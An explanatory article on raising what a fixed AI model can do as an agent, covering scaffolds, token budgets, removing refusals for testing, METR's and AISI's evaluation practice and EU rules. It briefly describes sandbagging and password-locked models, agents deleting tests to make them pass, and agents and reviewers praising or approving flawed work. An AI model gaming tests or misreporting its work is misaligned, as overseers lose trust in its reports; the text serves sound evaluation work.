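# Raising what a fixed AI model can do as an agent: scaffolding, inference compute and fewer refusals

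## What it means to raise the capability of a fixed model

A trained AI language model is a large file of numbers that don't change when the model is used. Yet the same model can finish a task in one setting and fail at it in another. Better software around the model, more computation per task and fewer refusals to do parts of the work all help. Evaluators, who test what a model can do and how dangerous that might be, call getting a model to show the full capability it already has *elicitation*.

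Elicitation costs much less than training. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of advanced AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, hoped that a small team could work through its elicitation guidelines within a month. So a model's capability in practice can keep rising long after training ends, and people other than its developer can raise it.

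### From a language model to an agent

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*, the strengths of the connections between the small processing units of a neural network. Training sets them in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as running the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the weights, for instance by training further on chosen examples (*fine-tuning*) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The weights stay the same during *inference*, when the finished model is used.

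On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It receives the text as *tokens*, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens one after another. It cannot open a file or run a program. A second piece of software, the *scaffold* (or harness), runs the model in a loop and carries out actions for it. A model in such a loop is an *agent*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most other agents follow the same steps.

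Suppose a company's accounting program, which has several hundred thousand lines of code, has produced wrong monthly totals since its last update, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold combines general instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request into a first prompt, which it sends to the model. The model will probably reply with a *tool call*, a piece of text in an agreed format that specifies an action for the scaffold to take, such as running the program's tests. The scaffold runs them, appends the results to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The next tool call may be to read a particular file, and the one after that to make an edit. The loop ends when a reply contains only a message to the user and no tool call. The full record of the attempt is its *trajectory*.

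Because every request includes the history so far, the total number of tokens read grows much faster than the trajectory. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 rounds the trajectory is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. Over *n* rounds of *k* tokens each, the model reads roughly *kn*²/2 tokens. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows quadratically, but Codex limits the computation by caching, which reuses the work already done on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. An evaluator who counts every token read will still get the large total, which is one reason *token budgets* (the most tokens, read and written, that a model may use in one attempt) run into the millions.

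A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in a single call, including both input and output. Repairing a large program can easily exceed it. Codex then *compacts* the conversation by replacing the long history with a shorter summary. If the summary omits that the fault is in the currency table, the agent has to find that out again.

### The three methods

An evaluator can first improve the scaffold. A minimal one for the accounting job offers only a command line. A better one might add a proper editing tool, a file of notes that survives compaction, an instruction to reproduce the fault before touching the code, and a second copy of the model to review the change. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses such techniques. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists access to tools, prompts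 that encourage breaking a task into parts, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. These additions help the model put what it can already work out into the program, without teaching it any accounting.

The company can also increase inference compute, the computation spent while the model works on the task, without changing the scaffold. The extra tokens can go into one long attempt, in which the agent tries a repair, sees the tests fail, undoes it and tries something else. They can also go into ten separate attempts, from which the company keeps one that passes the tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls these serial and parallel allocation. Parallel attempts only help if something, here the tests, can identify a good repair among them.

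Refusals and safeguards can also keep an agent from finishing a task. Suppose the wrong totals came from a security hole that let an outsider alter the records. To show that the repair closes the hole, the agent should demonstrate that the old attack worked before the repair and now fails. A model trained in post-training not to help with attacks may decline this step, which is called a *refusal*. Or the model might comply, but a *safeguard classifier*, a separate system that screens requests and outputs, detects wording typical of an attack and blocks the message. Either way, the company gets an unfinished repair. For testing, a developer can turn off the classifier or provide a *helpful-only model*, a version with little or no training to refuse.

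In practice the three methods overlap. Adding a copy of the model as a reviewer changes the scaffold, but it also uses more inference compute. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) shows how hard the effects are to separate. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments with successive levels, the higher a scaffold scored, the more it cost, though the model and its reasoning setting stayed the same. More inference may have produced the better scores. But success also raises the cost, because an agent that reaches a further level has more left to do.

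### What stays fixed

In the strict sense, a fixed model is one whose weights do not change. Adding scaffolding or raising the token budget leaves the weights unchanged. So does turning off a safeguard classifier, since the classifier sits outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a *model* and ChatGPT as a *system*, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Under this distinction, a filter on inputs or outputs is part of the system.

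A helpful-only model may not count as the same fixed model, because it is often a further-trained variant of the released model, or one that went through different post-training, and so has different weights. METR (2024) expected in its elicitation guidelines that small amounts of fine-tuning, which is a form of training, would probably remove ethical refusals. The evaluator then has to assume that the underlying skill is unchanged. The extra training could have made the model slightly better or worse at following long instructions, for example, and a comparison between the two versions would mix that change with the effect of fewer refusals. If both versions repair ordinary programs equally well, the assumption looks reasonable. Without such a check, a higher score for the helpful-only version is weaker evidence that refusals had lowered the released model's score.

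### Why a score is a lower bound

An agent with scaffold *h*, token budget *b* and refusal setting *r* solves a share *S*(*h*, *b*, *r*) of tasks. The capability that matters for a safety judgement is the largest value of *S* across all the set-ups somebody could realistically build. A test measures *S* for only one or a few of these set-ups, so its score is a lower bound on that capability, apart from the noise of testing on a limited number of tasks.

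One legitimate success shows that the model can repair the accounting program, but a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because each might have a cause other than a lack of ability. METR sorts these causes by how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Spurious" failures include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, an answer the agent submits unchecked with plenty of budget left, and an ethical refusal. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure, since it has no obvious fix. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. For example, if an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, making it less careful would help on that task but hurt on others. METR had not tested whether these categories hold up and called its recommendations informed guesses.

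Fixable failures occur in real evaluations. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic reading of 6,390 test records, which found refusals and tool faults among other problems. Tight token budgets also make models look less capable than they are. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare them to giving a human expert far too little time in an exam. AISI points out that if the share of solved tasks is still rising when the tokens run out, the final score cannot be the most the model can achieve.

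Which set-ups count as realistic depends on who might use the model. A thief who has copied the weights can fine-tune them, which the public can't do. But many users of a widely released model will try many prompts and tools, and METR considers it hard to put an upper limit on what they might find. METR also raises the possibility that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the relevant skill. Active elicitation makes this harder to do. AISI also uses elicitation to model malicious actors with different levels of technical ability, expertise and access to computation. With the same weights, the lower bound on the model's capability may be much lower for a lone amateur than for a well-funded team.

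However, this argument assumes that the successes are genuine. A model may have seen the solution during training, or the scoring program may contain a mistake. METR's guidelines also allow an evaluator to count a run as a success if only a spurious failure prevented it from succeeding, and METR acknowledges that misjudging such failures can make the result too high. The result can therefore be treated as a lower bound only after someone has verified that the test was free of these errors.

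### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An agent told to make the accounting tests pass could simply delete them. Nearly any coding agent can delete a file, so whether it deletes the tests depends mostly on its *propensity*, the evaluators' term for what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. *PropensityBench* (2025) separates propensity from capability by giving the agent a dangerous capability ready-made, as a tool. It then measures whether the agent uses the tool, regardless of whether the agent could have built it.

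Refusal is a matter of propensity, but it interferes with measuring capability, because a model that declines the security step in the repair may be able to carry it out. Evaluators want to keep such tendencies from affecting a capability test, and METR designed its tasks to avoid cases where performance depends heavily on a model's "disposition". Removing refusals would spoil a propensity test, which is meant to measure those tendencies.

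The lower-bound argument does not apply to propensity. If an agent never deletes a test in a hundred runs with one scaffold, that sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on how often it will do so with another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against a bolder version of this inference, from the bare model's answers to the behaviour of an agent built on it. A bare model and an agent differ in their inputs, their outputs, their interactions with their surroundings and the processing between input and output, and the inference requires behaviour to stay the same across all four differences. The paper acknowledges that both its reasoning and its experimental evidence are preliminary. Even so, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who wants to certify an agent by questioning the model.

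### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. It compares these techniques by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with computation *C* and given the technique scores as well as a plain model trained with computation *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

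In one of their cases, the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. On two sets of mathematics problems, this improved Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-weight version did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much computation to train, and the gain is about 9. In another case, a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible actions helped GPT-3.5 score higher on a programming benchmark than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt, a gain of more than 10. The scaffold also used an estimated 80 times as much inference.

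Most of the gains exceeded 5 and some exceeded 20, while fine-tuning, when a method needed it, typically cost under 1% of the original training. However, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they warn that the original researchers may have picked benchmarks that favored their methods. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little to improve performance on the task. And because several of the methods include fine-tuning, the survey covers cheap improvement in general, not only improvement that leaves the weights unchanged.

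In March 2024, METR tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of GPT-4. It gave them 195 fairly easy tasks from 12 families, including fixing servers, solving programming puzzles and answering questions that required browsing the web. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off. With the same basic scaffold, GPT-4 straight out of pre-training (with an adjusted prompt) solved 5±2% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30±6%. METR reports the difference as 26 percentage points, though the rounded figures give 25. METR's most elaborate agent gained about as much when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

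METR then tried to get better results from the June model by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. The success rate rose 8 points to 38±6%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a scaffold can easily make an agent perform worse.

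By the strict definition, only the 8-point gain came from raising the capability of a fixed model, because the 26-point gain came from OpenAI's post-training, which changed the weights. METR took the result as tentative evidence that capability is hard to raise dramatically once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR may have overestimated the gains, because it picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents and spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. It may also have underestimated them, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service and left many obvious techniques untried. AISI revised this picture in 2026, when it found that larger budgets substantially raise scores on many agent tasks and that newer models gain more from them than older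 ones.

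## Planning the test and setting the baseline

How much elicitation a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. A crude scaffold may be enough to show that an agent can find a security hole, but supporting the claim that it can't takes far more work. So the evaluator should first write down the claim, including how much human help the agent gets and how often it must succeed.

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and asked whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running independently of humans. It measured a 50% *time horizon* (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time) of about 2 hours 42 minutes. To support the claim that the models could do neither, METR extrapolated from past growth to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026,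 and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either. The gap between the measured horizon and 20 hours has to cover measurement errors as well as six months of progress, and METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough could exceed it.

### Whose resources to match

The evaluator next names the user or attacker whose resources the test should match. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI commit to elicitation at least as strong as the misusers in a given risk scenario could achieve. The elicitation must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent tools or scaffolding.

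A description of an attacker can be specific. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "non-state external threats" as operations by roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. An evaluator using that definition would need a large token budget and weeks of work on the scaffold. To represent a curious customer, the evaluator might need only the public product and a few dozen prompts.

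The access people will have to the model matters as much as the money they can spend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives the example of fine-tuning a model during testing if OpenAI plans to release its weights, since anyone could then fine-tune it.

### Tasks, a held-out set and a baseline

The tasks should test the ability that the claim is about and span a wide range of difficulty. METR's *Resources*, a collection of tasks and guidance for evaluators, estimates each task's difficulty by how long a person with the relevant expertise would need. METR wrote most of the tasks from scratch so that models would not have seen the solutions in training. But it acknowledged that the tasks measured general engineering and research ability, which is only loosely connected to particular dangers. To support a claim about a model's ability to find security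 holes, an evaluator needs tasks that involve finding them.

Suppose the evaluator has 100 such tasks. The evaluator could use 30 to try out prompts and tools (the *development set*) and leave the other 70 untouched until the scaffold is finished (the *held-out set*). A scaffold developed on the same tasks that produce the score may become fitted to their quirks (*overfitting*). Related tasks should go in the same set. If five tasks involve the same accounting program, for example, a note about its file layout written for one would help with the other four.

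The evaluator then fixes a baseline of one scaffold, one token budget and one refusal condition, such as the released model with its safeguards on. Changing only the scaffold shows what it adds, though a later experiment that varies all three together may change that estimate. The final claim should rest on the best set-up available, which need not be the baseline.

A developer's own scaffold isn't necessarily the best choice for testing its model. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably did worse in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in METR's default scaffold, with an estimated time horizon below one hour in Codex. METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different style of work.

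### METR's elicitation guidelines

Under METR's March 2024 guidelines, evaluators who have a development set to practise on start with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. The scaffold must let the model reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR expected AI developers to have significantly better agents than this, for instance with more advanced browsing tools. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators should use the one that performs best. If the model follows instructions or handles tools worse than models of the previous generation, the elicitation has probably gone wrong.

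The evaluator next reads the failures on the development set and sorts them into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. Bugs always count as spurious. To decide whether a model's bad habit is also spurious, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, whether GPT-4 could learn to recognise it accurately, and whether it recurs in the same direction. By these criteria, repeatedly stopping to wait for approval is spurious, and so is claiming to be unable to use the internet when a browser is available. If an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take, METR counts the failure as real because the errors don't go in a consistent direction.

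On the development set, the evaluator fixes all the spurious failures and tries to reduce the others. The evaluator can stop when no major type of failure remains, or when the five most important are gone and new ones keep appearing. On the held-out set, the evaluator may still fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the attempt as a success, but real failures still count as failures. For a trade-off, such as excessive checking, the evaluator can either keep patching it on the held-out set or make a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set and accept what remains.

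All this leaves much to the evaluators' discretion, so METR wants them to explain every failed run in writing, which lets a third party compare the explanation with the transcript. It also wants them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Evaluators can also check the procedure by running it on a "password-locked" model, trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. Good elicitation should recover the hidden ability without the password.

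When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method or experimentally tested the sorting of failures into real and spurious. Which failures count as real also changes as scaffolds improve. For example, METR counted as real an agent's difficulty in compressing everything it has learned on a long task into its context window, but compaction in scaffolds like Codex now at least reduces this problem. A "real" failure is therefore best understood as one that nobody had an obvious fix for at the time. To check these judgements, METR sensibly proposed having another team try to improve the score substantially afterwards.

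Separating faulty tasks from the agent's own failures can change a result noticeably. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked, and it identified seven as problematic. Excluding those seven raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main estimate and warned that looking for faulty tasks only among the failures biases the result upwards.

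### How many attempts per task

An agent's result on a task can vary between attempts, so one attempt per task gives a noisy estimate of its success rate. Suppose the agent makes 5 attempts at each of the 70 held-out tasks and succeeds in 175 of the 350, a success rate of 50%. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 350), or 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 55%.

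But attempts at the same task share its difficulty. If the first fails because the program uses a language the model handles badly, the second will probably fail too. Say the agent always solves 25 of the tasks, never solves another 25, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. Let *B* be the variance of these success rates between tasks and *W* the average variance of a single attempt within a task. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each,

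standard error = √((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*).

Here *B* is 0.179 and *W* is 0.071, so the standard error is √((0.179 + 0.014) / 70), or 5.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, twice as wide as the naive one. The 350 attempts are only as informative as 91 independent ones.

Even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would reduce the margin only from 10.3 points to 9.9. Using the same total number of attempts to try 350 similar tasks once each would reduce it to 5.2 points, although someone would have to write the other 280 tasks. For an average score, a few attempts per task are usually enough, after which new tasks help more than further attempts.

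The calculation changes when the evaluator compares two scaffolds on the same 70 tasks. The choice of tasks affects both scores, so *B* drops out if the claim is only about those tasks. If both scaffolds have the same *W*, the margin on the difference is about 4 points with 5 attempts per task and 2 points with 20. A claim about other tasks would need a wider margin, because one scaffold may help on some tasks and hurt on others. METR's evaluation shows a related effect. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, so errors for different models are highly correlated, and comparing two models is more reliable than the wide intervals suggest.

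Ruling out success at one particular task takes many more attempts. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max try two long software projects five times each, counting runs by an early version, and all ten attempts failed. If each attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of five failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵. This stays above 5% for any *p* up to 45%, so five failures are weak evidence that the model can't do the task. An evaluator needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when *p* is 10%. A success rate that low still matters if the attacker in the claim can retry easily and recognise a success.

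Repeated attempts also help find broken tasks. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Scores this scattered may mean that the instructions have two plausible readings or that the software sometimes crashes.

### What the developer has to tell the evaluator

An outside evaluator can choose the scaffold and the budget but can't see how the developer trained the model. On 5 November 2025, a day after it first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

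METR also needed to know whether OpenAI had trained the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning, because reading that reasoning would then be a poor way to catch deliberate underperformance. OpenAI reported no direct training pressure of this sort.

Other questions concerned *affordances*, the things a model's surroundings allow it to do. OpenAI stated that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model had no access to security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR assumed that all of these answers were true and did not verify any of them independently, so its conclusion depends partly on their accuracy.

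Technical details of the access can matter too. The interface METR used couldn't generate several responses in one call, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR compensated by allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later.

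METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the report. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. Still, it cautioned the public against treating the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

### Legal and company requirements

The EU code gives evaluators a stronger basis for such requests. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date the underlying legal duties took effect and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers don't have to follow the code if they show in another way that they comply with the law.

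Signatories commit to elicitation that is at least "state of the art" and that minimises the risk of both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The European Commission's examples are adapting inference compute, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Its definition of elicitation is broader than the one evaluators usually use, because it covers propensities as well as capabilities.

The code also sets out what evaluation teams should get:

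- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods;
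- enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable.

Independent outside evaluators should get the same resources, and developers may not store or analyse their test data without permission. By comparison, METR had nine business days, counting the first and last, between first getting access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and producing its preliminary report. But "adequate" is open to interpretation, and signatories don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if they can't find qualified ones.

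The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers' practices with these commitments. The practices it recorded included flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, is more specific about the set-up. It calls for the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test tasks on safety grounds. It treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's reports of the results parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian requirements, adds a safety margin. OpenAI has sometimes treated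 a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule this out.

These policies are changing quickly. On 18 August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under Version 2 of the framework, one way to reach that level depends on what a "tool-augmented model" can do, so the scaffold is part of what evaluators have to test. By 18 November, OpenAI required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to use inside the company and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Each review considers whether the protections are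 sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so evaluators now need a good estimate of what the model can do under strong elicitation well before release.

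## Building a scaffold for long tasks

An evaluator can start from a bare agent loop and add a part whenever the transcripts show the agent failing for lack of it. Long tasks need more parts than short ones because an agent that works for hours fills its context window, loses track of what it has finished and builds on its own early mistakes.

In March 2026, Anthropic described scaffolds it had built for runs of several hours. In one test, it asked its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a single sentence, for a program for making retro video games. The program had to include a level editor, an editor for the characters' images, rules for the characters' behaviour and a mode for playing the finished games. Anthropic gave this request to a single agent and to a scaffold of three agents. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

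### Where a bare loop fails

Researchers call the basic agent loop *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting, because the model reasons in writing before each action. The loop lets a model test a program while writing it and use any error messages to make the next edit, instead of having to write the whole program in one attempt without running it.

Anthropic's single agent built editors that looked reasonable, but in play mode the characters appeared on screen and did not respond to the controls. The code linking the character definitions to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was. An agent working in a loop can correct only the mistakes that appear in results it checks, and this one appeared when somebody tried to play.

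### Tools and their documentation

A model's only information about a tool is the text that the scaffold puts in the prompt, which gives the tool's name, purpose and expected inputs. If a search tool returns only the first ten matches and its description omits this, the agent may treat those ten as the complete list. Tools also determine which results the agent can see. Anthropic, for example, gave one of its three agents a tool for controlling a web browser, so it could click through the game maker as a user would.

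This text takes up space in every call. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and measured the instructions and tool descriptions each scaffold sends with every step. The total was 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. Over 100 steps, the model processes 1.66 million tokens of this text in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent, though caching makes most of these tokens cheap.

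Extra tools don't necessarily help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting the tools from 15 to 2 raised the success rate from 80% to 100%. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on 45 hard coding tasks changed by at most one task. A talk at the 2026 European conference of AI Engineer described two ways to save context space. The scaffold can load only the heading of a set of instructions and fetch the rest when the agent needs it. The model can also write code that makes a series of tool calls and returns only the final result.

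### Planning and review

Without a separate planning step, Anthropic's agent started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features. The three-agent scaffold therefore began with a planner, which expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten stages. Anthropic told the planner to describe what the program should do and leave out detailed technical design, because a technical mistake in the plan would carry over into everything built on it.

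A plan can also limit an agent's performance. METR saw Opus 4.5 follow a four-step plan in Claude Code and find only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. The model submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach.

Another weakness was that when Anthropic asked agents to judge their own work, they praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. So the scaffold used a separate agent as a reviewer. Before each stage, the builder and the reviewer agreed in writing on what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for the level editor. The reviewer then used the program in a browser and graded it. If any grade fell below a threshold, the stage failed and the builder received a list of faults. This time the game was playable, although a character sank into a platform and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

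The first versions of the reviewer found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. An Anthropic engineer spent several rounds reading the logs, looking for places where the reviewer's judgement differed from his own, and rewriting its prompt. The comparison with the single agent is weak because it covers only one run of each, the scaffold's developer judged the results, and the better run cost over 20 times as much.

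A scaffold can also review actions before the agent takes them. METR's *Triframe* scaffold consults an adviser before every step, has several copies of the model propose actions, and has further copies compare them. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. This could help where an action is hard to undo. For example, one METR task limits how many times the agent can query a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries on a script that didn't print the answers.

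### Compaction, resets and notes in files

When the history outgrows the context window, a scaffold without context management has to stop. In Liu and Han's tests with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, running out of context ended 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent, and at most one in each of the two scaffolds that compact the history. Most of the 11 were on tasks that the other scaffolds also failed, so running out of context was often a sign that the model was already stuck.

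The crudest way to free space in a full context window is to drop the oldest messages, but this loses whatever the agent learned early on. Compaction replaces old messages with a summary, but repeated summaries still lose detail. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000 and a summary takes up 10,000. A run of 1,000 steps then needs ten compactions. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular fact from the first step, the fact survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

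OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a scaffold can affect a model's score. In the benchmark's games, the agent has to work out the rules by playing. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

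Even with compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic turned to *context resets*, in which the scaffold starts a fresh agent with an empty context and a handover document. The new agent doesn't carry over the old one's clutter, but it has only the information in the document.

Notes in files make such handovers safer. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* summarises a design that Anthropic published in November 2025. Agents that lost their memory between sessions had left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too soon. In this design, the first agent writes a list of features and a progress file, and sets up version control to record changes to the code. Each later agent makes some progress in its session and leaves the code working. In *Long-running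 Agents*, a guide for developers, Osmani estimates that someone could build a working version in an evening from a short script and a structured text file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic sell on top of this makes the pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that stores the complete history in a log outside the context window. Nobody can know in advance which details a later step will need, so the agent can fetch any part of the log again, including parts that a summary left out. If the scaffold's own program crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

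### Helper agents

Searching a large program for one function can fill the context with irrelevant files. A helper agent can do the search in its own context and return only the answer. Claude Code's main agent decides when to start helpers to search through code or plan the next steps.

Helpers can also divide the work. In Anthropic's hosted service, several agents can run at once, each can use several machines, and one agent can pass a machine to another. Anthropic notes that deciding which machine should do what is harder than working on a single machine, and that earlier models couldn't do it. Agents that share a job also need a reliable way to communicate. In the game-maker scaffold, one agent wrote a file, and the next read it and replied in writing.

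An evaluator should check that the token budget includes the helpers' work. Liu and Han limited steps in all three of their scaffolds, but the limit applied only to the main conversation, not to calls by helpers.

### Parts that newer models no longer need

Each part of a scaffold rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that assumption may stop being true. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the context resets. Anthropic first tried to simplify the game-maker scaffold by cutting it back radically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so it switched to removing one part at a time. During this work it released Opus 4.6, which it expected to need less scaffolding. With the new model, the division into stages was unnecessary, but the planner still helped. The reviewer helped only on work near the limit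 of what the model could do alone, so Anthropic moved the reviewer to the end of the build.

The simplified scaffold then built a music production program in about four hours for $124, and the building agent worked coherently for over two of those hours. The reviewer still found important gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

### Scaffolds that models write

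Models can also do some of this engineering. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent has access to the code, scores and full trajectories of every scaffold tried so far. It works out what went wrong, writes a new scaffold and adds the results to the collection. *HARBOR* (2026) reports that this method gained 7.7 percentage points on LawBench, a legal benchmark, with a quarter of the context tokens. HARBOR's own method searches automatically for better settings without changing the code. In one system that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews, the best scaffold did worse when paired with a model it didn't match.

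In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for a fixed weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The test had 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each model could use 195 labelled examples while building its scaffold, before a person ran the finished version on the full test. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 0.49 without a scaffold to 0.76 across 57 runs, and to 0.91 in the best run. A scaffold designed by people reached 0.94. The scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its accuracy to 0.68.

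But some of this isn't elicitation in the strict sense. In 31 of the 57 runs, the scaffold included ordinary code that worked out some answers by rule, and on one of the four question sets the best scaffolds reduced the whole problem to such rules. The builder's code then supplies the skill, and the score no longer shows what GPT-5.4-mini can do. It still shows what someone with access to a strong builder could get from a cheap model, which may be what a safety claim is about. An evaluator has to decide whether the test should measure the model alone or what a strong builder can get from it.

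The gains were smaller for a better model. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.26 on average and Gemini-3.5-flash gained 0.11. On two question sets where Gemini was already strong, scaffolds slightly lowered its scores. The tests consisted of short questions, so they are weak evidence about scaffolds for work that lasts hours.

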